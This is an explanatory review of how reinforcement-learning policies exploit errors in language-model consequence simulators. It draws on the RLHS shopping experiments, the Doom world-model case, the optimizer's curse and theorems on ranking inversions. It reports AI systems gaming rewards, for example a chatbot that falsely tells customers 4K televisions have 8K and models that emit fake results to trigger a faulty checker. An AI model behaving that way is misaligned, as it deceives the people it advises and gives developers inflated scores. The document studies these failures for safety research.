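# How reinforcement-learning policies exploit errors in language-model consequence simulators

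## What a consequence simulator is and what it means to exploit one

A consequence simulator is a language model that predicts what would happen if someone acted on the output of another AI system. Developers use these predictions in place of real results when they train AI assistants. For example, an assistant recommends a television, the simulator writes a short account of how the purchase turned out, and the assistant's training score depends on that account.

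The simulator's account can be wrong. If it predicts better outcomes for certain kinds of advice than would really occur, training tends to produce more of that advice, and scores rise while the people who follow it fare no better, or fare worse. This failure is called simulator exploitation. A related failure appeared earlier in research on games and robots, where agents often learn inside a learned model of their surroundings, known as a world model.

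### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next pieces of text and sampling from them, so the same prompt can lead to many different answers. Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward, makes use of this variation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns points for moving a mug towards the sink and loses points for breaking it. For a language model, each trial is an answer that receives a reward. The model being trained is the policy, meaning the rule that sets how probable each output is for each input.

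One widely used update rule is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, set out compactly. For a single task the policy produces a group of $n$ outputs, and each output $\tau_i$ gets a score $r_i$. Subtracting the group's average score gives the output's advantage, $A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$. Training then shifts the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

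$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i),$$

where $\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ is the probability that the policy gives to that output. Outputs that beat the average become more probable and the rest become less so. Suppose four answers score 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The average is 0.6, the last answer has an advantage of +0.3, and the update pushes the policy towards answers like it. Nothing in the calculation depends on why that answer scored 0.9.

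Left alone, this process can carry a model a long way from where it started. A common brake is a penalty for drift, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give the usual form. The policy maximizes the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference model (normally a copy of the policy from before this training) and $\beta$ the price of drifting. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part.

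The KL penalty measures only how far the trained model has moved from the starting model. Suppose a chatbot gives a certain false answer 10% of the time before training and 90% of the time after. The divergence on that question is about 1.8, so with $\beta$ at 0.05 the penalty lowers the reward by less than 0.1. If the change raises the average reward on that question by more than the penalty, the penalty will not prevent it.

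### The simulator in the training loop

Liang and colleagues built a training pipeline that uses simulated consequences and tried it on shopping, restaurant and course advice. In the shopping version, training works as follows.

1. The policy advises. It is a chatbot with a table of three products in its prompt, listing a price and eight features for each. The customer cannot read the table and has to ask. The customer also has a fixed requirement, say a television with 8K resolution, and may prefer the cheapest product that meets it.
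2. A simulated person decides. A language model playing the customer reasons in writing about the conversation, then picks product A, B or C, or buys nothing.
3. The simulator predicts the result, for instance whether the purchased television meets the requirement.
4. An evaluator, also a language model, takes the conversation together with the simulated result and says which of two shops served the customer better.
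5. Training updates the policy from these judgments, 10,000 of them for each kind of advice.

In the main experiments, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, predicted the results and did the evaluation, so a blind spot in that model could affect any of these three steps. The chatbots were smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

The last step can take different forms, which affect what training can exploit. Liang and colleagues collected the comparisons before training the policy. In one version, they used them to train a reward model, a network that scores an answer directly, and then trained the policy against that network. In another, they fitted the policy to the comparisons without a reward model. Yang and colleagues have the simulator grade fresh outputs at every training step. This lets the policy exploit the simulator's errors more directly, because the simulator grades each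 new habit the policy picks up. With a reward model in between, the policy can also exploit that model's own mistakes, a separate problem with its own literature.

True utility, meaning how well the customer actually fares, is easy to measure in the artificial shop because the researchers wrote the product table. Liang and colleagues score it as 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the purchase fails the requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. In one of their examples, the shop sells two 8K televisions, at $1,860 and $1,438, and a third television at $1,010 whose resolution the table does not specify. A customer who needs 8K gets a utility of 1 from the $1,438 television and about 0.77 from the $1,860 one. Such a table seldom exists outside an artificial shop, which is the main reason for simulating consequences.

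### Why developers simulate outcomes

Real consequences are slow to arrive, and some harm the people who experience them. Liang and colleagues cite the material and ethical difficulty of exposing real people to real consequences to get a training signal. Zhu (2026) adds in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that trial and error takes many attempts, and many real settings can't easily be reset between them.

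Training experiments with language models have used simulators in three ways. One is to simulate customers, as in the shop, and another is to simulate a conversation partner, called a user simulator. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a person whose goal the assistant could not read directly. The conversation ran for up to five exchanges, and two other language models then scored it. They say they simulated the conversations because doing so scales, costs little, and keeps half-trained models away from people. Their simulator doesn't score the conversation, but it strongly influences the scores because it writes one side of the conversation. In some runs, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) takes the reward from the user simulator itself.

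The remaining use is predicting the results of experiments. Here the policy is an agent that writes machine-learning code, and its reward should depend on how well the code performs. Yang and colleagues point out that generating programs and running them scale very differently. Many outputs can share the same hardware during generation, but each finished program needs its own isolated environment, loads its own data and trains its own models. They therefore have a language model predict the outcome from the task and the program, and use real execution for only about a tenth of the groups. Training ran three to four times faster. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* that a single real run can take hours and that most runs end in programs the agent throws away. They also note that when a prediction replaces the run, a wrong prediction feeds the search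 false information. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) also uses a language model to predict results, but puts records of real experiments into its prompt and keeps adding the real outcomes of a few top-rated proposals.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys other applications, where language models replace websites, terminals and software tools during training, in several cases with no access to the real system.

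### Exploitation, error and tampering

Simulator exploitation is a gain in simulated outcomes, produced by training, that comes from the simulator's errors and brings no gain in true utility. Yang and colleagues supply notation that makes this more exact. They write the simulator's score for an output as

$$\hat{r}(\tau) = r(\tau) + b(\tau) + \xi(\tau),$$

where $r$ is the score that reality would give, $b$ is the error that survives averaging over repeated predictions, and $\xi$ is noise with mean zero. Averaged over everything a policy produces, the noise drops out. The change in simulated score over a training run is therefore the change in true score plus the change in average $b$. In exploitation, growth in $b$ supplies the gain and the true score stays put or falls. Many real runs will presumably mix genuine improvement with some inflation, and then a comparison of the policy before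 and after training can show progress on both measures while part of the simulated gain is still spurious.

Not every simulator error can be exploited. If a simulator adds 0.2 to every score, GRPO cancels the error when it subtracts the group average, so the policy gains nothing from it. Random errors slow learning but don't favour any particular behaviour. A policy can exploit an error that varies with something the policy controls. Suppose a simulator tends to report a satisfied customer whenever the chatbot has called the 1,010-dollar television an 8K set. That claim may be rare among the chatbot's early answers, so a test on those answers would find the simulator mostly accurate. Training then makes the claim common because it earns a higher reward, and the simulator becomes less accurate on the policy's new answers even though the simulator has not changed.

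For the same reason, high accuracy measured before training is weak reassurance. It matters more that the simulator ranks outputs correctly, including outputs that nobody has produced yet. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) bases its formal definition on this idea: a simulator is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better.

Tampering with the reward means interfering with the program or record that produces the score, as when an agent with access to the right files overwrites its own result. A policy that exploits a simulator only produces an output, as it is supposed to, and the scoring code runs exactly as its developers wrote it. Some cases are harder to classify, such as an answer containing text that the simulator treats as an instruction. This is better classed as exploitation, because the code still runs as written.

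Dharna and colleagues also distinguish anecdotes in which the system satisfied a badly chosen objective exactly as written from those in which it achieved a sound objective through a flaw in the environment. Simulator exploitation is closer to the second kind. Rewarding a purchase for meeting the customer's requirement is reasonable, but the predicted purchase is wrong. Because the prediction also determines the reward, a developer who looks only at the scores will have trouble telling a bad objective from a bad environment.

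A policy can exploit a simulator without intending to, and without containing any representation of it. Sampling produces varied answers, some of which happen to trigger a favourable mistake, and the update makes those answers more likely. In the example of the four answers above, the update reinforces the one that scored 0.9 by the same amount whether it was better advice or the simulator mispredicted its consequences. A capable policy might also learn to model its simulator and target its weak points, which could well make the problem worse.

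### The origin: an agent trained inside a learned game

The classic demonstration, from Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), used a policy far too simple to intend anything. The task was a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across the room throw fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the task counts as solved at an average above 750. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random and used them to train two networks, one to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player dies. Together the networks formed a playable imitation of the game. The policy, a controller with 1,088 parameters, then learned entirely inside this imitation, through an evolutionary search that kept the versions that survived longest.

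In early runs the controller found a way of moving that kept the imitation monsters from firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it. This doesn't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the search could find this policy. First, the imitation was only approximate, and a successful policy tends to visit situations far from the random games the imitation had learned from. Second, the controller received the predicting network's internal state as input, which gave it much more information than a player gets from the screen.

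To counter this, they made the imitation less predictable. The network outputs probabilities for what comes next, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the program samples from them. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each controller over 100 games in the real environment.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
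| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | not given | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers were almost perfect in the learned game but slightly worse than random play in the real one. At a temperature of 1.15, which made the learned game harder, the controller scored 1,092 in the real game and 918 in the learned one. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later version of the work, reports the same two scores.

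The table's most dramatic row, for a temperature of 0.10, is a poor example of exploitation. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the imitation monsters never fire at this temperature, whatever the player does. Any policy would score well there, so the search did not have to find an error and had no reason to learn dodging. This is an extreme case of ordinary simulator error. The table does not include scores for random play inside each learned game, which would have shown how much of the gap came from the search. The fireball-extinguishing behaviour is better evidence of exploitation because it depended on particular movements. The learned-game scores alone would have pointed to the worst temperature, so choosing 1.15 required scores from the real game.

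Ha and Schmidhuber expected harder tasks to need repeated rounds in which the current controller gathers new real experience and the world model is retrained on it. A language model used as a consequence simulator often gets no such correction. It may be frozen, with general knowledge from its training text but no records from the particular shop or laboratory it simulates. Li and colleagues describe the result as a recurring failure in this kind of training, in which the simulated responses move away from anything a real environment would return as the policy reaches situations the simulator never learned about. An assistant also has many more possible actions than the Doom controller, which could only move from side to side. It can write any text, and in many designs that text goes straight into the simulator's prompt.

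## What theory says about optimizing against an imperfect simulator

A simulator can be right on average and still mislead a developer who acts on its highest scores. If its errors are random, the top-scoring output probably scored that high partly by luck. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The effect appears even when no policy is trained against the simulator, and its size is easy to calculate.

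### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Suppose $n$ outputs are equally good, with true score $r$. The simulator gives each one $r$ plus an independent error from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. On average the highest score then exceeds $r$ by $\sigma\kappa_n$, where $\kappa_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists exact values for small $n$, including $\kappa_{16} \approx 1.77$. For larger $n$, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives

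$$\kappa_n \approx \left(0.2069 \ln(\ln n) + 0.942\right)^4.$$

With $n = 1000$, $\ln n$ is 6.91 and the logarithm of that is 1.93. The bracket comes to 1.342 and $\kappa_{1000}$ to 3.24.

If $\sigma$ is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best of 16 outputs looks about 0.18 better than it is, and the best of 1,000 looks about 0.32 better. The inflation grows slowly, not quite doubling when the number of outputs increases more than sixtyfold.

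The expected inflation is largest when the options are equally good. For three such options and errors with a standard deviation of one, it is 0.85. It shrinks as the true values move apart, because a clearly better option usually ranks first regardless of the errors. A correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007 gives 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart.

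When the outputs differ in quality, selection brings real improvement as well as inflation. If the true scores have standard deviation $s$, the share of the winner's apparent lead that is real is $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) adapts this standard result to language models. With $s$ and $\sigma$ both at 0.1, the best of 16 appears to beat the average by 0.25, and half of that is real. Random error therefore makes selection less useful than it looks, but picking the top score is still better than picking at random.

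That reassurance covers only a single choice from a pool. Hu and Tang studied a loop in which small language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, and a program keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a fixed set of test items. The final scores exceeded accuracy on 600 other items by 13 to 20 percentage points when the test set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites improved on the instruction they would replace. Hu and Tang show that random error can do harm when so few rewrites are improvements. If every rewrite makes performance slightly worse and each round uses fresh test items, the loop sometimes accepts a rewrite that scores better by chance, so performance gradually declines even though every accepted rewrite appeared to be an improvement.

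### Errors that a policy can learn

Random errors favour no particular behaviour, so over many training updates a policy can exploit only errors that vary with its output. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if, once the true reward is known, it doesn't depend on the question or the output. Otherwise the error is systematic, as when it depends on whether the output contains a certain word.

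Suppose a reassuring phrase appears in 2% of a chatbot's answers and adds 0.3 to the simulator's predicted satisfaction score without helping anyone. The phrase raises the average prediction by 0.006 before training and by 0.3 once every answer contains it. Averaging 100 simulator runs per answer would cut the random error to a tenth but leave the phrase's bonus unchanged.

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic checker errors on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer. They trained two small language models with deliberately faulty checkers. Flipping rewards at random, at rates of 20% or 50%, mostly delayed learning. Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any output containing "Certainly", the model's accuracy stalled below the level it reached with a sound checker. When the trigger word was "python", accuracy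 fell to almost zero, because the model began to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result instead of simply adding the word to good solutions.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and similarly concluded that whether the policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. The studies covered checkers and judges rather than consequence simulators, but the update rule does not depend on where a reward comes from, so the distinction should apply to simulators too.

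### Ranking inversions

The more general theory compares whole policies. It describes the world as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the policy chooses an action, and a transition model gives the probability of each possible next state. In the artificial shop, the state would cover the conversation and the customer's situation, the action would be the chatbot's next message, and the transition model would describe what the customer does next and how the purchase turns out. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action. The value of a policy, $J(\pi)$, is its expected total reward, where a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1.

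Errors can enter through the reward function or through the transition model. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied faulty reward functions. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfies

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it. This proxy may score two plans equally when the owner prefers one, but it never ranks the worse plan higher.

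The safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, and another cleans the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen always. The proxy scores the first policy higher (0.6 against 0.5), although its true value is lower (0.6 against 1.5). Skalse and colleagues prove that once the set of policies is rich enough, a proxy reward avoids every such inversion only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same value.

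Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues ask the same question about transition models in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*. They keep the reward function fixed and let $\mathcal{T}$ stand for the real transitions and $\mathcal{T}'$ for the simulated ones. The pair is exploitable if there are policies with

$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi).$$

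This is a ranking inversion. It is a weaker condition than simulator exploitation as defined earlier, because it requires only that two such policies exist, not that any training run would move from one to the other.

Their main theorem has a geometric explanation. A policy is a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of its actions. At each point, one arrow (the gradient) shows the direction in which simulated value rises fastest, and another does the same for true value. Suppose a chatbot can ask about the customer's requirement more often, or reassure the customer more often. In the simulator, each unit increase in either habit adds 1 to the value. In reality, asking adds 1 and reassurance adds 0.5. If the chatbot reduces asking by 2 small units and increases reassurance by 3, simulated value changes by $-2 + 3 = +1$ and true value by $-2 + 1.5 = -0.5$. A small step in this direction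 and a small step in the opposite direction therefore give two policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order, even though its only error is in the relative worth of two habits that both help.

Such a direction exists whenever the two arrows are not exactly aligned. If they are aligned everywhere, the simulator ranks all policies correctly. This last step is the hardest part of the proof. It relies on the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so agreement in one small region implies agreement across the whole space.

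The result, Corollary 1, applies to any policy set that contains an open subset, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment of it. On such a set, every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of transition models is exploitable. A pair is non-trivial if neither model gives all policies the same value, and non-equivalent if the two models rank the policies differently. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't rule out exploitability, because those sets also contain open subsets.

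### Why a short list of policies gives no guarantee

A developer might want to compare only a few policies, such as ten saved versions of one chatbot. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list of policies there is a proxy reward whose ranking differs from the true one only in its ties, and which does not score all the policies as equal. Such a proxy, like the one that left out the kitchen, never reverses the order of two policies. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the proof needs one more mild condition. A similar result for simulators would guarantee a model whose ranking has different ties from the real one but no reversals.

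Bhamidipaty and colleagues show by example that such a model may not exist. Their world has two states and two actions, and in each state one action earns a reward of 1. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and a third takes it in only one of the states. However the world moves between states, the first policy has the maximum value, the second has a value of zero, and the third falls in between. Every possible simulator therefore ranks these three policies exactly as reality does, so none differs from reality in the safe way that the guarantee for rewards promises.

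This example is harmless because nobody could exploit a simulator there, but the general guarantee still fails. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave open which finite lists are safe, so in practice a developer has to check. Ten chatbots form 45 pairs that a simulator could rank wrongly, and reliable real-world measurements of all ten would show the correct ranking of every pair.

### How large an inversion can be

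Many inversions are too small to matter. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore also define $\varepsilon$-exploitability, which requires $\pi$ to outperform $\pi'$ by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ in reality, and $\pi'$ to outperform $\pi$ by more than $\varepsilon$ in the simulator. They then ask how long the simulator's horizon can be before an inversion of that size becomes possible.

The answer rests on the simulation lemma, a result from 2002 by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh that limits how wrong a policy's simulated value can be. Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the real and simulated next-state probabilities, taken over all states and actions. Total variation distance is the biggest disagreement about the probability of any event. If the simulator says that a purchase will satisfy the customer with probability 0.9, and the real probability is 0.7,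 the distance for those two outcomes is 0.2. Let $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ be the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count. With rewards between 0 and 1, the version of the lemma from Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, limits the error in any policy's value to

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

Lobel and Parr track how much probability the simulated and real futures share. At least $1-\delta$ of it remains shared after each step, so at least $(1-\delta)^t$ remains after $t$ steps. The original lemma's bound includes new errors even on futures that have already diverged. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a horizon of 100 steps, the original bound is 99 out of a possible 100, and the improved one is about 50. They also show that a policy that is optimal in the simulator falls short of the best real policy by at most $2B$.

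The step from there to inversions is short. If $\pi$ is better than $\pi'$ by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality and worse by more than $\varepsilon$ in the simulator, the errors on the two policies must add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. Neither error can exceed $B$, so such an inversion is impossible when $B \le \varepsilon$. Solving $B = \varepsilon$ for $h$ gives the safe horizon of Theorem 2:

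$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

Take $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The expression under the root is $0.81 + 40 = 40.81$, its root is 6.39, and $H = (1.1 + 6.39)/2 \approx 3.7$. A simulator whose next-step probabilities are never off by more than one percentage point is guaranteed free of inversions larger than a tenth of one step's maximum reward only up to an effective horizon of 3.7 steps. The formula gives these values for other cases:

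| Worst-case error $\delta$ | Safe horizon, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Safe horizon, $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10.6 | 32.6 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 11.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

No better guarantee is possible from $\delta$ alone. Suppose one habit keeps a customer indefinitely, another carries a 1% risk at every step of losing the customer for good, and the simulator attaches the risk to the wrong habit. Its predictions for any single step are off by only one percentage point. But if a kept customer is worth 1 per step, then over an effective horizon of 100 steps the safe habit is worth 100 and the risky one about 50, and the simulator reverses these values.

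### Why the worst case dominates for language models

Because $\delta$ is a maximum over all states and actions, it can be large even when the simulator is accurate on average. For example, a simulator could be nearly perfect on ordinary advice but predict a satisfied customer with probability 0.95 whenever the advice contains a certain guarantee, when the true probability is 0.05. Then $\delta$ is at least 0.9, and with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the safe horizon is barely more than one step. In this framework the first step's reward depends only on the current state and action, so a horizon that short puts almost no weight on the simulator's predictions. Since an assistant can write any text, it would be surprising if no phrase had such an effect.

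Measuring $\delta$ is also difficult for a simulator that writes prose. Two accounts of the same happy customer in different words count as different states, so the distance can be close to 1 even when the simulator gets everything important right. The distance is informative only after someone groups the accounts by outcomes that matter, such as whether the television met the requirement.

A large $\delta$ removes the guarantee but does not mean that anything is wrong, and $\delta$ is a poor guide to which of two simulators is safer to train against. Bhamidipaty and colleagues computed the actual inversions in small three-state worlds with a horizon of 10 steps. One simulator with $\delta = 0.81$ had a largest inversion of 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. Another was closer to reality, with $\delta = 0.64$, but its largest inversion was 4.35. A simulator that mixed the true probabilities with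 30% uniform noise produced no inversion among the policies they compared.

### Exploitation as a kind of reward hacking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* states in Proposition 3 that whenever a wrong simulator reverses the ranking of two policies, a wrong reward function could have reversed it in the real world. The construction uses visit counts, which measure how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If policy $\pi$ is really better but the simulator ranks $\pi'$ higher, the new reward is the visit counts of $\pi'$ minus those of $\pi$, both measured in the real world. This reward is positive for the actions $\pi'$ takes more often, so it ranks $\pi'$ above $\pi$.

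The equivalence is limited because the new reward reproduces one mistaken comparison but may not match the rest of the simulator's ranking. The new reward also would not look like anything a developer might write, so inspecting the actual reward function would not reveal the problem.

Some reward hacking could not come from any error in the transition model. Suppose the true reward is 1 for action $a_1$ and 0 otherwise, while a faulty reward is 1 for action $a_2$ and 0 otherwise. Always choosing $a_1$ scores higher than always choosing $a_2$ under the true reward but lower under the faulty one, which is reward hacking. No error in the transition model could cause this reversal, because neither reward depends on what happens after the action. A simulator is therefore exploitable only if the score depends on the events it predicts. A developer could avoid the problem by scoring the text alone,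 but would lose the simulated consequences.

### From an inversion that exists to one that training reaches

Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and the same is true of exploitable simulators. The example with asking and reassurance contains inversions, but training would raise true value at first. Training follows the simulator's arrow, which increases both habits equally, and true value rises by 1.5 when each habit increases by one unit. Training does harm only where the simulator's arrow and the arrow for true value point more than a right angle apart. That could happen later, for example once the chatbot already asks every time and further reassurance begins to crowd out useful information. In that case, true value would rise for a while and then fall, a pattern also seen with learned reward models.

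How soon a policy learns to exploit an error depends on how often its answers already trigger it. If a share $p$ of answers contain a phrase that adds $b$ to the score and changes nothing else, the slope of the average score with respect to the phrase's log-odds is $b\,p(1-p)$. This slope measures how strongly training favors the phrase, and it is about 250 times as large at $p = 0.5$ as at $p = 0.001$. At the lower frequency, fewer than 2% of groups of 16 answers contain the phrase, so a short training run may barely change how often it appears. In a longer run, its frequency may change little for a long time and then rise rapidly.

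The faulty-checker experiments are consistent with this. Gupta and Joshi report that the loss of accuracy tracked the product of the trigger's reward advantage and its initial frequency, and that the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. But rarity is weak protection, since Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse in one case even though the checker's initial false-acceptance rate was very low.

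The theorems on inversions also assume a finite number of states and actions and a policy that observes the full state. An assistant usually can't see what the customer needs, and the proofs don't cover that case. Corollary 1 also doesn't apply to language models because there are vastly more possible conversations than a network has parameters, so the policies a network can represent contain no open subset of all possible policies. The local argument about arrows still works within the policies the network can represent, since it needs only some adjustment of the parameters that raises simulated value and lowers true value. With billions of parameters, the two arrows are very unlikely to align exactly, but this is a plausibility argument. Neither it nor the theorems predict how much true value a given training run will lose. Yang and colleagues come closer to answering that question with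 a convergence bound in which the simulator's bias and noise each add an error term.

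## The argument that simulated hindsight removes the incentive to mislead, and its test

An assistant can exploit a simulator's error only if something the assistant does affects that error. Liang and colleagues build on this point in their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the source of the artificial shop and its simulated customers. They accept that the simulator will make mistakes, but argue that these mistakes don't distort the assistant's incentives as long as they don't depend on what the assistant said. If a simulator wrongly predicts that a television will satisfy its buyer, and would predict this whatever the assistant said about it, then lying about the television can't improve the prediction.

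The benefit of hindsight is easiest to see with real outcomes. In the theoretical analysis of a 2024 workshop version, Liang and colleagues considered simply delaying human feedback. Someone who has plugged in the television no longer has to guess its resolution, so an earlier false claim about it can't inflate the rating in the same way. A simulated outcome can be wrong, so the argument for simulation also requires that the simulator's errors be independent of the assistant's words.

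### Foresight value and hindsight value

After a conversation ends, the customer acts on their state of mind, $z$, which includes what they now believe about the televisions. The result of those actions also depends on the facts, $s$, such as which televisions have 8K resolution. Let $EU(s,z)$ be the expected utility of everything that follows the conversation, with later rewards discounted, given $s$ and $z$.

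Liang and colleagues then define two averages of this quantity:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s,z)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid z_W)}\left[EU(s,z)\right].$$

In foresight value, the facts come from $b$, the customer's beliefs after the conversation, while in hindsight value they come from $P$, the simulator's probabilities given its information $z_W$. The customer's state of mind appears in both formulas because it determines what the customer buys.

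In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs an 8K television, but the shop's three sets, priced at $1,021, $1,816 and $1,486, all have 4K resolution. A chatbot trained on ratings given right after the conversation told the customer that the first and third sets had 8K, and the customer bought the cheapest. This purchase is worth +1 judged by the customer's beliefs, but −1 judged by the product table. If the chatbot had answered honestly, the customer would have bought nothing, for a utility of 0. The lie therefore raises foresight value by 1 and lowers hindsight value by 1, provided the simulator has the right facts.

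Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often uses ratings given as soon as a conversation ends. These ratings, called foresight feedback, reward a chatbot for raising expectations. The chatbot learns to invent or exaggerate good features and leave out bad ones, which Liang and colleagues call positive illusion.

Their formal results concern a narrower question, namely how long the evaluator has to wait. Suppose the evaluator sees only the first $N$ steps of what follows. The difference in utility between two assistants, measured over those steps, is then off by at most

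$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is 18 for $N = 0$, 2.2 for $N = 20$ and less than 0.1 for $N = 50$. A second result carries this over to an evaluator who chooses between two outcomes and picks the better one more reliably the larger the difference.

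Both results assume that the evaluator sees what would really happen. If the simulator's facts are wrong, simulating more steps will not correct them, and the formula does not bound that kind of error. The case for simulated outcomes depends instead on the independence argument.

### What goes wrong when the simulator reads the claims

Liang and colleagues point out that when the simulator is a language model, a developer can leave the conversation out of its prompt, and so out of its information $z_W$. This blinded simulator receives the customer's decision but none of the chatbot's claims. It may still be inaccurate, but they write that the assistant has "no incentive to manipulate" those inaccuracies.

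The shop with three 4K televisions shows what this is meant to prevent. Honesty there earns 0, and a false claim leads to a purchase that is really worth −1. Suppose the simulator does read the conversation. With probability $q$ it treats the claim as true and predicts a suitable purchase, worth +1. Otherwise it predicts the real result. The lie's expected score in training is

$$q \cdot 1 + (1-q)\cdot(-1) = 2q - 1,$$

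which beats honesty once $q$ exceeds one half. At $q = 0.6$ the lie earns 0.2 in the simulation and costs a real customer 1.

A cautious customer doesn't change the threshold. If the false claim leads to a purchase only with probability $d$, the lie scores $d(2q-1)$, which is smaller but still positive whenever $q$ is above one half. Whether a suitable product exists matters more. If one does, an honest chatbot can earn the maximum of 1 by recommending the cheapest suitable set, and a false claim can at best equal that. On this scale, the incentive to lie is concentrated in conversations where no product suits the customer.

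Blinding the simulator prevents the chatbot's words from affecting the score through the simulation. But they can still affect it through the customer's decision and the evaluator's rating. The models that produce the decision and the rating both have to read at least part of the conversation or react to it.

### The customer's decision

The simulated customer has to read the chatbot's advice, because good advice would otherwise have no effect either. In the prompt they print for this step, Liang and colleagues accordingly ask for a choice based on the conversation.

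This dependence leaves a gap in the independence argument. Let $P(a \mid m)$ be the probability that the simulated customer makes decision $a$ after reading message $m$. Let $u(a)$ be the true utility of that decision and $e(a)$ the simulator's error about it. The message's expected score is

$$\sum_a P(a \mid m)\,\left[u(a) + e(a)\right].$$

With a blinded simulator, $e(a)$ is the same whatever the chatbot said. The total error, $\sum_a P(a \mid m)\,e(a)$, still depends on the message, because the message affects what the customer decides.

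Suppose a blinded simulator tends to predict that expensive televisions have 8K resolution, and gives the 1,816-dollar set a 70% chance of meeting the requirement. It then values that purchase at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, when the true value is −1. A chatbot that lies about the set and sells it scores 0.4, and an honest one scores 0, so the simulator rewards the lie without having seen it. Training can make such lying a general habit if the simulator's error correlates with something the chatbot can see, such as the price.

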